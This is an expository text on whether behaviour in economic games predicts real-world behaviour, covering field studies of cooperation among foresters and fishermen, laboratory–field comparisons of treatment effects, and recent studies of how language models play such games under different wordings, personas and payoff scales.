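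In *From the Lab to the Field: Cooperation among Fishermen*, Jan Stoop, Charles Noussair and Daan van Soest gave recreational anglers at a trout pond in the Netherlands a reason to catch fewer fish for the benefit of their group. Unlike participants in laboratory games, the anglers did not cooperate, whether restraint earned the group money or more opportunities to fish. Additional treatments ruled out the type of participant and the move away from the laboratory as explanations, which left the activity itself. Unlike keeping tokens in a laboratory game, fishing was enjoyable, and the experimenters' payoffs did not include the enjoyment anglers would lose by stopping.

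Stoop (2011) reports that neither punishment nor rewards increased cooperation among anglers at the pond, although both usually do in laboratories. The anglers in the study punished mainly those who did not cooperate, and rewards came from relatively cooperative people. In Ethiopia, enforcement seemed to be what made cooperation effective. One plausible reason for the difference is that the Ethiopian groups had written rules, and members went on living beside anyone they fined.

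The pond experiments measure the overall level of cooperation among anglers. They do not show whether the anglers who would contribute most in an ordinary public-goods game also fish with the most restraint, so they are compatible with Fehr and Leibbrandt's results.

### What the successful studies have in common

| Study | Did the real task resemble the game? | Who was compared | Real-world outcome | Did the game predict it? |
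|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rustagi, Ethiopia | Closely | Groups | Young trees counted by foresters | Yes, where there were grazing bylaws |
| Fehr and Leibbrandt, Brazil | Closely | Individuals | Holes in traps, mesh of nets | Yes |
| Carpenter and Seki, Japan | Closely, within a crew | Fishing crews | Productivity | Yes |
| Voors and colleagues, Sierra Leone | Fairly closely | Individuals | Behavior in one project | No |
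| Gurven and Winking, Bolivia | Loosely | Individuals | Sharing and collective work | Little |
| Laury and Taylor, United States | Loosely | Individuals | One donation | Partly |

A close match between game and task seems to help, but it was not enough in Sierra Leone. The successful studies differ more clearly from the others in using outcomes that reflect many decisions. A count of young trees, for example, reflects the conduct of about 26 members over several years. Two of the other studies relied on a single project or donation.

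The Ethiopian study also measured play more reliably. About 14 members of each group took part, and nearly all individual scores lie between 0 and 1, so chance in who happened to play could give the group averages a standard deviation of at most about 0.13. The actual standard deviation was 0.28, which means at least three quarters of the variance between groups must come from something else. Some of that remainder could still come from differences between sessions, for example if the experimenter explained the game better to one group than to another.

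With only 51 groups, this study had an 80% chance of detecting a simple correlation only if the true value was about 0.38 or more, so luck may have exaggerated the relation. Comparisons of individuals can have much larger samples, but their measures of behavior are noisier, both in the game and outside it. Six studies are too few to tell which of these features matters most, especially as most of the studies with good outcomes also have a close match.

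### Does cooperation protect a commons, or does a commons teach cooperation?

People who live with a well-run forest see every year that restraint is worthwhile and that others show it too, and they could bring this habit to the game. The correlation would then be real, but good management would have made people cooperative, rather than the other way around. The difference matters to a development agency that plans to save forests by making people more cooperative, but not to one that only wants to know which groups have healthy forests.

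Rustagi, in *The Interdependence of Formal Rules and Civic Capital in Commons Management*, considers reverse causation unlikely because the groups' cooperativeness and rules predate the tree counts. But the members played the game in 2008, three years after the first count. Rustagi therefore has to assume that their cooperativeness had changed little since before 2005, while the longest-running evidence of stable choices described earlier covers about four months.

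Foresters counted the trees again in 2012 and 2013, after the games, and the results held up in the 27 groups with data. This is limited evidence that cooperation helped the forests, because the two counts had a correlation of 0.78. Suppose that people had learned to cooperate by 2008 because their forests were doing well, giving a correlation of 0.5 between the game and the first count, and that cooperation then had no effect on the trees. The game would still have a correlation of 0.39 (0.5 × 0.78) with the second count. A better test would compare groups whose forests were alike in 2005 to see whether the more cooperative ones had gained more trees by 2012, though with only 27 groups it would have little statistical power.

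The number of mature trees, which reflects the state of the forest before the programme, was unrelated to cooperation or bylaws. Cooperative groups therefore did not simply inherit better forests, but they could have learned to cooperate between 2000 and 2005. Comparing broadleaf trees with conifers does not establish the direction of causation either, because a grazing ban that worked for reasons other than cooperation would also save the broadleaf trees, and its success could then teach people to cooperate.

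In *Market Exposure, Civic Values, and Rules*, Rustagi (2024) compared Ethiopians from the same clan who attend the same market but live at different distances from it, and found that greater exposure to the market strengthened both civic values and rule-making. People there trade mainly in livestock, where a seller can easily cheat a buyer who knows less about the animal. The markets grew out of military camps, and Rustagi argues that commanders chose the sites for defence, not trade. Some differences in cooperativeness would then have arisen independently of how well people managed their forests, which makes it more plausible that cooperation came before good forest management. However, a nearby market could also affect the trees directly, for instance by changing how many cattle people keep.

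The best evidence that work can teach cooperation comes from Brazil. *Ode to the sea* (Gneezy, Leibbrandt and List, 2014) compared 219 fishermen on a lake with 102 on the coast about 50 kilometers away. Lake fishermen work alone, using light equipment in small boats. Waves, currents and heavier fish force sea fishermen to use large nets, which crews of two to eight men haul in together. It is difficult to detect when one of them pulls less hard. Incomes were similar in the two places. The researchers met no fisherman who had moved from one to the other, so cooperative men had not simply chosen the sea.

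The sea fishermen contributed more in a public-goods game, trusted more and returned more in a trust game, and made more equal ultimatum offers. They also gave more to an orphanage outside their communities. They took no more risks in an investment task, so risk tolerance does not explain their greater trust. Women who did not fish were equally cooperative in both places, which suggests that the difference came from the work rather than some other feature of life on the coast.

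The comparison is flawed because the lake and sea fishermen played the games in different orders. Most lake fishermen played the public-goods game in the spring of 2008 and the trust and ultimatum games that fall. The sea fishermen played all of them in one session, starting with trust and ultimatum, so they had already made decisions about trust and fairness before the public-goods game. They also came from only three sites. The result for women makes a purely regional explanation less likely, but it does not rule out an effect of game order among the men.

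The comparison of lake and sea fishermen shows that a fisherman's contribution in a game may be partly a product of his working conditions, and might change if he changed jobs. Gneezy and colleagues also mention that, in the same villages, lake fishermen were keener than sea fishermen to compete individually, and that this gap emerged with work experience. The comparison does not prove that the causation behind the Ethiopian correlation is reversed, because causation can run in both directions at once.

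Random assignment can separate the two directions of causation more cleanly. In northern Liberia, James Fearon, Macartan Humphreys and Jeremy Weinstein studied a reconstruction programme in which villages selected by lottery elected committees and chose their own projects. These villages later raised more money than the others in a public-goods game that funded a real community project, so experience of collective decisions can increase cooperation. A later analysis found the increase where men and women played together but not where only women played. Nobody has run the reverse experiment on a forest, which would require randomly making some groups more cooperative and waiting long enough to measure the effect on tree growth.

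## Directions of effects and sizes of effects

The study in Liberia measured a treatment effect, because a lottery decided which villages joined the programme. Many laboratory experiments also compare two conditions. Finding out only whether a change raises or lowers giving requires less accuracy from a laboratory experiment than forecasting donations does.

### The argument for direction

Kessler and Vesterlund (2015), in *The External Validity of Laboratory Experiments*, argue that the debate between Levitt and List and their critics centered on a standard that few experiments try to meet. Their argument has four premises, though they leave the second one implicit:

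1. Most laboratory experiments are designed to find out whether a change raises or lowers some behavior. Few experimenters expect the size of the change to be the same elsewhere.
2. A result has to carry over only in the respect in which the experimenter claims it is general.
3. A direction carries over if the outcome always moves the same way as the treatment increases, and if no difference between the laboratory and the outside setting reverses the effect.
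4. Nobody has shown that the differences Levitt and List emphasize, such as scrutiny and stakes, reverse effects found in the laboratory.

They conclude that most laboratory results are externally valid in the respect that matters.

In Al-Ubaydli and List's notation, *g*(*x*, *x*′, *z*) is the effect of changing a treatment from *x* to *x*′ under background conditions *z*. Write *z*ᴸ for conditions in the laboratory and *z*ᶠ for those outside. A claim about size requires the effect to be equal in both places, while a claim about direction requires only that

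$$g(x, x', z^L) \times g(x, x', z^F) > 0.$$

The dictator in the earlier worked example can meet this condition without meeting the stricter one. Doubling the stakes lowers the share she gives at moral weights of both 50 and 25, but by different amounts. If her moral weight falls to 15, she gives nothing at either stake, so the effect disappears. A researcher relying on the laboratory result would then wrongly expect an effect, even though the effect has not reversed.

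Levitt and List accept much of this argument, writing that qualitative laboratory findings probably generalize, even from experiments affected by their concerns. Kessler and Vesterlund add that effect sizes from field experiments don't reliably generalize either. When List and David Lucking-Reiley raised the seed money in a university fundraising campaign from 10 to 67 percent of the goal, contributions rose nearly sixfold, but few people would expect the same increase in every other campaign.

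The argument does not cover the best-known results from the games, which are amounts rather than directions of effects. For example, the finding that dictators give 28 percent has no direction, except that it is above zero. Kessler and Vesterlund set aside studies that estimate the strength of a preference, and they doubt that estimates of generosity hold outside the lab. They say that expecting one measured preference for giving to predict all charitable acts is like expecting a shopper's demand for one good to predict her demand for every good.

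### When a direction reverses

Laboratory and field experiments have sometimes found opposite effects. Kessler and Vesterlund discuss two cases, one of which is the all-pay charity auction, where every bidder pays her bid whether or not she wins. Theory and laboratory experiments both implied that such auctions raise more money than other fundraising methods, but two field studies found that they raised less. The theory and the experiments were based on the assumption that everyone would bid, but many potential donors in the field did not.

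The other case involves the Dutch auction, in which the price falls until someone accepts it. Dutch auctions earned less than sealed-bid auctions in laboratory experiments, but Lucking-Reiley found the opposite in a field study. The price fell by 0.75 to 2 percent of its maximum every second in the laboratory, and by about 5 percent a day in the field. Elena Katok and Anthony Kwasnica later tested both speeds in a laboratory and found that the Dutch auction earned less when the price fell quickly and more when it fell slowly.

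Kessler and Vesterlund attribute these reversals to experimenters leaving out an important feature of the real situation, not to the laboratory method itself. The clock-speed experiment supports this view, since it reproduced both results with participants who knew they were being studied. But the distinction is little help to a charity choosing an auction format, because the charity cannot know beforehand which features the experimenter left out. The claim that a direction carries over whenever the experimenter's model is correct is also hard to refute, because any reversal can be blamed on the model.

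It can also be unclear which direction should carry over. List found that sports-card dealers charged women more because they used sex as a clue to what a customer would pay. In Lima, Marco Castillo and colleagues found that men, who were willing to pay more for a ride, did worse when bargaining over taxi fares. The claim that sellers charge more to groups they expect to pay more carries over from card dealers to taxi drivers, even though "women pay more" does not. The broader claim is more useful, but applying it requires knowing who will pay more in the new market.

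Kessler and Vesterlund also suggest that a change with no effect in a controlled laboratory is unlikely to have one in a more complicated setting. Rondeau and List's fundraising study is a counterexample, because announcing a lead donation did little in the laboratory but worked well with supporters of the Sierra Club. Experiments by Jan Potters, Martin Sefton and Vesterlund suggest a possible reason. Seeing an earlier contribution raised later ones when people were unsure how valuable the public good was, but not when they knew. A large first gift can reassure people who doubt a charity, but players who already know a game's payoffs don't need that reassurance.

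### Comparing laboratory and field effects

Catherine Eckel and Philip Grossman compared two ways to subsidize charitable gifts and found the same direction of effect in the laboratory and the field. Under a one-for-one match, a donor who gives $10 provides the charity with $20. Under a 50 percent rebate, she can give $20 and get $10 back, so she and the charity end up with the same amounts as under the match. A donor who cares only about these sums should treat the two offers alike. However, charities received more under matching in the laboratory experiments, and so did Minnesota Public Radio in a later field experiment. A plausible reason is that many people decide what to give with little thought about the subsidy. Someone who gives $10 under either offer provides $20 with the match but only $10 with the rebate, and she could have this habit in a laboratory as easily as at home.

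Andreoni and Vesterlund found in the laboratory that women's giving responds less than men's to the price of giving. Kessler and Vesterlund report the same difference in how donations respond to tax rates and how tips respond to the cost of tipping.

Laboratory and field estimates of one effect are similar in size as well as direction. In 2015 Daniel Herbst and Alexandre Mas pooled 11 laboratory studies and 23 field studies of how co-workers' productivity affects a worker's output. The field studies covered people such as fruit pickers and supermarket cashiers. On average, a 10 percent rise in co-workers' productivity raised a worker's output by about 1.5 percent in the laboratory and 1.1 percent in the field.

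The difference of 0.4 percentage points could easily be due to chance. Its 95 percent confidence interval, about −0.9 to 1.7, is consistent both with equal effects and with a laboratory effect twice as large as the field effect. Effects varied a good deal between studies, with a standard deviation of about 1.6 points around an average of 1.2. If true effects follow a normal distribution, more than a fifth of workplaces would have a negative effect. In the four samples where workers competed for scarce inputs, the estimates were roughly 1.6 to 1.9 points lower, enough to turn the average effect negative. Laboratory studies can therefore get the average right, but no single study in either setting reliably shows the direction of the effect in a particular workplace.

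Other effects nearly disappear outside the laboratory. Employers can describe the same bonus as a reward for reaching a target or as money that workers lose if they miss it. In the pooled results of *A reassessment of the potential for loss-framed incentive contracts to increase productivity*, describing the bonus as a loss raised output by 0.33 standard deviations in laboratory experiments and by 0.02 in field experiments. Both effects are positive, but the field effect is so small that an employer would gain almost nothing from it.

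### Splitting a restaurant bill

Students did not order less to save other people money in a restaurant experiment that Uri Gneezy, Ernan Haruvy and Hadas Yafe published in 2004. Groups of six ate together in Israel under different payment rules. Students who paid for their own orders spent about 37 shekels each, those who split the bill equally spent about 51, and those who ate free ordered about 82 shekels' worth of food.

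When six diners split the bill equally, a 12-shekel dessert costs the person who orders it 2 shekels and her companions 10. The low price encourages her to order it, but the cost to her companions should discourage her if she cares about them. To separate these effects, the researchers had other students pay a sixth of their own orders and paid the rest themselves. These students faced the same price as the bill-splitters but added nothing to their companions' bills, and they did not order significantly more. The bill-splitters therefore showed no sign of holding back for each other's sake, although students from the same pool had cooperated considerably in a laboratory game with similar incentives.

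The samples were small, so some restraint may have gone undetected. But the result shows why a claim about an effect's direction must describe the effect precisely. Diners in the restaurant consumed more when others shared the cost, but they did not visibly consume less when their consumption harmed others at the same table.

### Gifts from employers

Gift exchange at work is the clearest example of why the size of an effect matters. In the 1993 laboratory experiment by Ernst Fehr, Georg Kirchsteiger and Arno Riedl, workers chose an effort level between 0.1 and 1. Selfish workers would have chosen 0.1, but the average was about 0.4, and workers who were paid more chose higher levels.

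Whether a firm benefits from paying more than the going wage depends on how much extra work the higher wage buys. In the field experiments that Gneezy and List reported in *Putting Behavioral Economics to Work* (2006), unexpectedly generous pay raised effort at first, as predicted, but the increase faded within hours. With the same budget, the employer would have gotten more library data entered and more money raised door to door by paying the ordinary wage.

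*Gift Exchange in the Workplace* lists eight problems that could explain why field tests of gift exchange disagree, including small samples, raises too small to matter, tired workers and workers who hope the employer will hire them again. Kessler used laboratory experiments to study the game itself, and found that the firm's relative wealth, the value of effort to the firm and the range of actions open to workers all contributed to the gap between laboratory and field results. Being watched therefore does not explain the whole gap, though his experiments do not rule out that it matters.

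DellaVigna, List and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating Social Preferences and Gift Exchange at Work*, examined another missing piece, the cost of effort. In a laboratory game, the experimenter decides what each unit of effort costs the worker, but in a real job nobody knows. In their model, a worker chooses effort *e* so that

$$p + A = C'(e),$$

where *p* is her pay per unit of work, *A* is the value she places on working for this employer, and *C*′(*e*) is the cost of a little more effort. A gift may raise *A*. If effort responds fully to motivation, a 20 percent rise in effort reflects a 20 percent rise in *A*. If effort has an elasticity of only 0.2, the same rise reflects a 100 percent increase. (Both figures are for a worker who receives no pay per unit.)

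To measure this responsiveness, DellaVigna and colleagues varied both pay and gifts in an experiment where 446 people stuffed envelopes for charities. Neither doubling their pay for a batch from $7 to $14 nor giving them a thermos detectably changed how fast they worked. But paying 20 cents per envelope instead of nothing raised output by only 12 percent, so even a large change in goodwill would have been hard to detect.

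In another experiment, 300 people did two hours of data work for $60 and were then asked to stay for up to an hour more. Those who received neither a gift nor further pay stayed an extra 2.5 minutes on average.

| What the employer offered | Minutes gained | Average cost | Cost per minute gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| A $15 gift | 5.6 | $15.00 | $2.68 |
| 25 cents per minute | 13.1 | $3.90 | $0.30 |
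| 50 cents per minute | 27.4 | $14.95 | $0.55 |

(The costs follow from the average minutes worked.)

The gift increased work, as laboratory experiments predict, but spending about the same amount on ordinary pay produced five times as much extra work. A thermos given before the first two hours added 6.6 minutes, no less than the other gifts, so this experiment found no sign of the fading effect that Gneezy and List had reported.

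The researchers also used people's responses to pay to estimate how much a gift of money changed *A*. They could not reject the hypothesis that the change was the same in the two experiments and in a third one online. This suggests that the same preference can produce no visible effect in one task and a clear effect in another. But the evidence is weak, because the three estimates differed (0.15, 0.30 and 0.07) and the first two were imprecise.

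### Forty-five experiments on one question

Kessler and Vesterlund's argument depends on a laboratory experiment finding the right direction of an effect. If two reasonable experiments on the same question can find effects in opposite directions, neither result alone is a safe guide to behavior elsewhere.

For *Competition and moral behavior*, Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023) invited research teams to design an online experiment on whether competition affects moral behavior. They received 95 designs, selected 50 at random and ran the 45 that the teams completed. They randomly assigned 18,123 participants to the designs, about 400 to each, so the results could not differ because some designs had systematically different participants.

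The teams interpreted the question differently. In one design, participants reported how many puzzles they had solved, and those in the competitive condition earned a bonus for reporting more than a rival, so they could win by lying. In another, the best performer among 25 people on a computer task won £10, and everyone then decided how much of 50 pence to give to charity. A third team awarded symbolic medals and let people raise or lower each other's earnings.

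Across 45 designs, competition made behavior slightly less moral on average, by 0.086 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.027 to 0.144). But the true effect varied between designs with a standard deviation of 0.169, about 1.6 times the average sampling error of 0.108. The effect was negative at the 5 percent level in seven designs and positive at that level in two. If every design had the same small negative true effect and average precision, only about one in 350 would be expected to show a significant positive effect.

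Poor design does not obviously explain the variation in results. Other teams' ratings of a design's quality were unrelated to its result, though the evidence of variation was weaker among the better-rated half of designs. The type of moral behavior, the use of money prizes and whether immoral behavior could help someone win together explained about 6 percent of the variation. Four designs in which more people dropped out of one condition than the other may have exaggerated the variation somewhat, but the standard deviation would still be about 0.15 without them.

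If true effects follow a normal distribution, these figures imply how often a single design would give an effect in the wrong direction even with unlimited participants. The last column uses the larger variation, about 0.4, that Justin Landy and colleagues found between designs in psychology.

| Average effect across designs | Wrong direction, variation of 0.169 | Wrong direction, variation of 0.4 |
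|---|---|---|
| 0.086 | 31% | 41% |
| 0.2 | 12% | 31% |
| 0.3 | 4% | 23% |
| 0.5 | under 1% | 11% |

The 31 percent figure is uncertain, because both the average effect and the variation are estimates. Claims about direction are reasonably safe for large effects but not for small ones. A small p-value from one design doesn't change this, because it shows only that the effect in that design is unlikely to be zero.

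Kessler and Vesterlund could answer that competition may well affect lying, giving to charity and rewarding strangers differently, because these are different behaviors. They could then still defend narrow claims, such as that a particular kind of contest reduces donations. But they also maintain that experiments uncover general principles, and a principle about competition and morality has to hold across such designs. Huber and colleagues point out that earlier researchers had drawn equally broad conclusions from a single task. Their rules excluded laboratory and field designs, so results could vary more in the wider literature.

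List describes a 2024 analysis in which Felix Holzmeister and colleagues used 86 studies to compare how much effects vary with the participants, the design and the statistical analysis. Effects varied much more with the design and analysis than with the participants, and accounting for all three roughly doubled the standard errors. This suggests that trying a different task may matter more for treatment effects than replacing student participants, a long-standing worry among critics of laboratory experiments.

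Adding participants to one design reduces sampling error but not the variation in effects between designs. If that variation were as large as in Huber's study, a single design of any size would have an 80 percent chance of detecting an average effect at the 5 percent level only if the effect were at least about 0.47 standard deviations. Pooling several designs makes smaller effects detectable. With 400 participants per design, it would take about four designs to detect an average effect of 0.3 standard deviations with the same reliability, and about 43 to detect one of 0.086.

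## How wording and stakes change the play of language models

Researchers also run these games with *language models*, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model writes text in response to a *prompt*, so the prompt must describe the whole game, including the rules, the payoffs and the results of any earlier rounds. The researcher then extracts the choice from the reply, often with another program. The model receives no money, and its payoffs are usually only numbers in the prompt. Because models choose their words partly at random, researchers can send the same prompt many times and get a range of answers.

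Some researchers use language models as cheap substitutes for human participants. Others want to know how the models will behave, because people are starting to let models negotiate and buy things for them. For this second purpose, a model's choices in a test have to predict its choices in situations the test did not cover, but the model doesn't have to resemble a person.

### Cooperation rates of recent models

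*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested how 25 models from seven developers, including some of the most capable of early 2026, played 38 games. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, with GPT-5.4 at 48.4 percent and Gemini 3 Pro at 56.2 percent. People cooperate about 37 percent of the time when they play the game once.

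New versions of a model can behave very differently from old ones. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated 8.3 percent of the time, and Gemini 3 Flash 56.8 percent. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3 percent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano. Affonso describes this as a decline across generations, but GPT-5.4, a larger recent model, cooperated almost as often as GPT-4o Mini, so size may explain much of the fall.

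Models with fairly similar overall cooperation rates also behaved differently in the last round of ten-round games, when the other player could no longer retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 57 percent of final rounds, while Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 87 percent of first rounds but in no final rounds.

Affonso calls these patterns "strategic personalities", a term that suggests a disposition a model would carry from one situation to another. But the prompts described the prisoner's dilemma abstractly, with randomized labels for the two options, so the results don't show whether a model would behave the same way if the game came with a different story.

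### Forty descriptions of the same game

Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, tested whether changing the story around a game changes how a language model plays it. They define *behavioral portability* as how much the link between payoffs and actions stays the same when only the description of the decision changes. They wrote 40 payoff-equivalent descriptions for each of seven games. The proposer in the ultimatum game, for example, might be "Participant 365" in one description and "Employee 47" in another.

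They then varied the payoffs within each description and recorded the model's choices. They fitted a linear formula to the choices under some of the descriptions. This formula predicts the action from the payoffs, such as the size of a gift from the sum available. They applied it to a description they had left out and compared its predictions with those of a formula fitted to that description's own data. If the wording doesn't matter, the two sets of predictions should be nearly the same.

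To compare the formulas, they used the *total variation distance*. Each formula produces pairs of a predicted action *ŷ* and an actual action *a*. If *P*(*ŷ*, *a*) and *Q*(*ŷ*, *a*) are the shares of each pair under the two formulas, the distance is

$$TV(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{\hat y,\, a} \left| P(\hat y, a) - Q(\hat y, a) \right|.$$

It runs from 0, when the shares are identical, to 1, when the two formulas have no pairs in common. Here is an invented example in which gifts are either high or low:

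| Predicted gift, actual gift | Formula fitted to this description | Formula fitted to other descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| High, high | 60% | 30% |
| High, low | 10% | 10% |
| Low, high | 10% | 40% |
| Low, low | 20% | 20% |

Two of the rows differ by 30 percentage points each, so the distance is half of 0.60, or 0.30. If a score between 0 and 1 depends only on the predictions and choices, its average can differ by at most 0.30 between the two formulas. Accuracy differs by exactly 0.30, since the first formula is right 80 percent of the time and the second 50 percent.

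Dong and colleagues found the largest distances in the games that economists use to measure social preferences:

| Game | Average distance | Change with step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Choice between lotteries | 0.052 | −0.048 |
| Guessing a fraction of the average guess | about 0.20 | −0.010 |
| Two players with two options each | about 0.20 | −0.265 |
| Public goods | 0.464 | −0.067 |
| Ultimatum | 0.480 | +0.093 |
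| Dictator | 0.525 | +0.012 |
| Trust | 0.525 | −0.044 |

(The averages pool answers with and without step-by-step reasoning.)

Asking the models to reason step by step before answering reduced the average distance from 0.373 to 0.326. It helped most where the prompt set out the payoffs of a two-by-two game. In the ultimatum game it increased the distance, perhaps because reasoning about an offer leads a model to elaborate on what would be fair in the particular story.

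These distances make the effect of wording look larger than it probably is. The choices are the same for both formulas, so the distance depends entirely on how often the predictions fall into different bins. An average of 0.525 means that the predictions fell into different bins in at least about half of the cases, but it doesn't measure how far apart they were. In a separate check, once the payoffs were known, the description explained only another 7.6 percent of the variation in choices, or 3.4 percent with step-by-step reasoning.

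The models were also small or old by 2026 standards: GPT-4.1-nano, Gemma-3-12B and two versions of Llama 3.1. The larger Llama was no more portable than the smaller one. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, came close to the best of the other models in three games, but none of them was a dictator, ultimatum, trust or public-goods game.

Dong and colleagues argue that an agent that perfectly serves a user who cares only about payoffs must behave the same way under every description. That follows, but in social games users often care about more than payoffs. A user might want her agent to be more generous to a friend than to a company, and the agent can learn which it is dealing with only from the description. Krupka and Weber also found that people judge the same division of money differently in different situations. A change in play is therefore harder to defend when "Participant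 365" becomes "Employee 47" than when a stranger becomes a friend.

### Stories, personas and layout

The largest effects of describing a game as one between friends come from models that are now obsolete. *Same Game, Different Story* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4 cooperated in none of 300 prisoner's dilemmas described as a meeting between chief executives, and in 296 of 300 described as a conversation between friends. These rates were read off charts that Lorè and Heydari published in 2024 for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMa-2, not measured in new runs. Across four games, the friendship story raised cooperation by an average of 44 percentage points. The benchmark's headline figure is lower, at 31 points, because its designers shrank every effect by 30 percent to be conservative.

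Newer models can be just as sensitive to the layout of a prompt. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave each player a *persona*, a short description of the character to play. The persona was always a strategic player who wants to maximize his payoff, but it was written as a paragraph, a bulleted list or a table. When two copies of GPT-5.2 played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, copies given the bulleted list cooperated 76 percentage points less often than copies given the paragraph.

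The model also played against a program that always cooperates. Against this program, a player earns 3 points per round by cooperating and 5 by defecting. GPT-5.2 earned 2.00 points more per round with the table than with the paragraph. This is the largest difference possible, so it must have cooperated almost always with the paragraph and almost never with the table. It earned 1.46 points less per round with the list than with the table, which implies that it cooperated about 73 percent of the time with the list. Its cooperation rates with the list and the paragraph therefore differed by only about 27 percentage points, compared with 76 when copies of the model played each other. Repeated play probably widened the gap between copies, since each copy could respond to the other's defections by defecting.

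Persona layout had about as large an effect in Claude Haiku 4.5 (77 points), a smaller one in Gemini 2.5 Flash (36 points) and almost none in DeepSeek-v3.2 (1 point). Describing the same payoffs in moral terms also tended to raise GPT-5.2's cooperation. Changing how the prompt presented earlier rounds mostly shifted cooperation by less than 10 points.

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested 12 models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. Reversing the order in which two actions were listed lowered cooperation by 58 points in Qwen3-14B and by 40 points in Llama 3.1. Overall, though, changes like this, which only present the same information differently, made a significant difference in just 8 of 71 comparisons. Changes to what the model was told, such as a selfish persona or a moral framing, did so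 in 56 of 111. With ten runs per altered prompt, the study could easily have missed smaller effects.

GPT-5.2 is probably the most capable model in these tests of wording, so there is little evidence on whether the strongest current models are equally sensitive. The difference between GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-v3.2 suggests that researchers will have to test each model separately.

### Multiplying the payoffs

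If a player cares only about the payoffs, multiplying all of them by the same positive number leaves the game unchanged. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, tested this with 10,000 ten-round prisoner's dilemmas in five languages. The prompt described a criminal interrogation with penalties of 0, 2, 6 or 10, which the researchers multiplied by one of ten factors from 0.01 to 1,000. They also told each player either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish". They recorded a defection if they could not find a choice in a reply after three attempts, which happened in at most 2 percent of decisions.

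| Model | Lowest and highest cooperation across scales | Effect of the "cooperative" persona, penalties up to 1 | Effect of the "cooperative" persona, larger penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% to 45% | −22 points | +21 points |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% to 68% | −14 points | +2 points |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% to 87% | −46 points | +22 points |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% to 49% | −91 points | −68 points |
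| Grok 4.20 | 27% to 91% | −44 points | −30 points |

(The effect is cooperation under the "cooperative" persona minus cooperation under the "selfish" one.)

Every model's cooperation varied significantly with the scale. Cooperation rose in some models and fell in others, so the average across models varied by only 15 points and hid most of the effect. The largest changes came at the smallest scales, where the penalties were fractions such as 0.02. The models may have been responding to decimal notation more than to the size of the stakes, and the experiment cannot separate the two. Stake effects in humans are easier to interpret, because a person who plays for $100 instead of $10 can take home more money.

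More strangely, at the smallest penalty scales, all five models cooperated more when the prompt called them selfish. One possible reason is that a "cooperative" suspect in an interrogation confesses, which in the usual story of the prisoner's dilemma means defecting. That would not explain why the effect reversed in Claude and Gemini when the penalties were larger. A company could not rely on the instruction "You are cooperative" to make its agent cooperate.

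Within each model, sensitivity to scale also differed between languages by a factor of about two. Language itself may not be the cause, because the Arabic and Chinese prompts described penalties but told the players to maximize a reward.

In dictator games, language models tend to give more than people do and to split the money equally. In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) tested eight models released between 2023 and 2025 with ten neutral wordings of the task. They also varied the amount, the unit and the *system prompt*, the standing instructions a developer places before the user's message. DeepSeek and Claude models stayed close to an equal split throughout. Gemini 2.0 Flash was much less consistent. It tended to give away a larger share of larger sums, whereas people give a smaller share, and it was far more generous when the unit was "BTC" than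 "Bitcoin". The longer system prompt from DeepSeek's product made several companies' models more generous. Each model classified its own replies, so some of the differences could come from misclassified answers.

### Games the model has read about

A human participant may have heard of the prisoner's dilemma, but a language model has probably read instructions, results and commentary for all the standard games. It could reproduce the published answer without responding to the payoffs in the prompt. Disguising the game with a new story only partly solves this, because the story can change the model's play for other reasons.

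Bin Tareaf instead changed the payoffs so that the familiar answer no longer earned the most points. In an ultimatum game over 100 points, responders received 40 points if they rejected the offer, so a responder who wanted the most points would reject anything below 40. The offers followed a fixed schedule from 10 to 50 points, so every model faced offers both below and above 40.

Only one of the 12 models, a small version of DeepSeek-R1, rejected nearly all offers below 40 points and accepted the rest. It was also the only one trained to reason. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer in both versions of the game, even 10 points when it could have had 40. Qwen3-32B began rejecting offers of up to 30 points in the new version but accepted 33 and 37. Bin Tareaf interprets this as a memorized boundary, because people are usually said to reject offers below about a third of the total, but careless arithmetic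 could produce the same mistake.

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs changed so that cooperating always earned more than defecting, Qwen3-32B cooperated in all of the first nine rounds but defected in 32 percent of final rounds. Arithmetic errors would not easily explain this change, because the payoffs were the same in every round. The model had most likely learned that players defect at the end of this game.

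A model's ability to name a game when asked did not predict its behavior in any of these tests, so asking whether it recognizes a game is a poor check for memorization. Whether the model recognizes that it is being tested is a separate question. The models in these experiments were small, and larger ones may rely less on remembered answers or remember more of them.

### What counts as one participant

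A person who plays a dictator game is one participant whatever the instructions say, but a thousand replies from a language model could count as a thousand participants or as one participant answering a thousand times. Changing the persona might create a new participant or only change the question. The spread of answers also depends on the researcher, who can usually set the model's *temperature*, which controls how randomly it chooses words. At a very low temperature, almost every reply is the same.

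*From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) warns that treating repeated replies as independent participants exaggerates the sample size and makes estimates look too precise. According to *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025), a study that compares models should count each model as one case, while a study that compares prompts for a single model should count each prompt.

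Treating each reply from a model as an independent participant can greatly understate the uncertainty in its average play. Suppose a researcher writes 40 descriptions of a game and collects 100 replies to each. The model cooperates half the time on average, but its rate varies between descriptions with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. If she treats the 4,000 replies as independent participants, the standard error of the average is 0.8 points. If she uses the average to estimate how the model plays under descriptions of this kind in general, the standard error is about 3.2 points. Collecting 1,000 replies to each description would hardly reduce this error, because it comes mostly from having only 40 descriptions.

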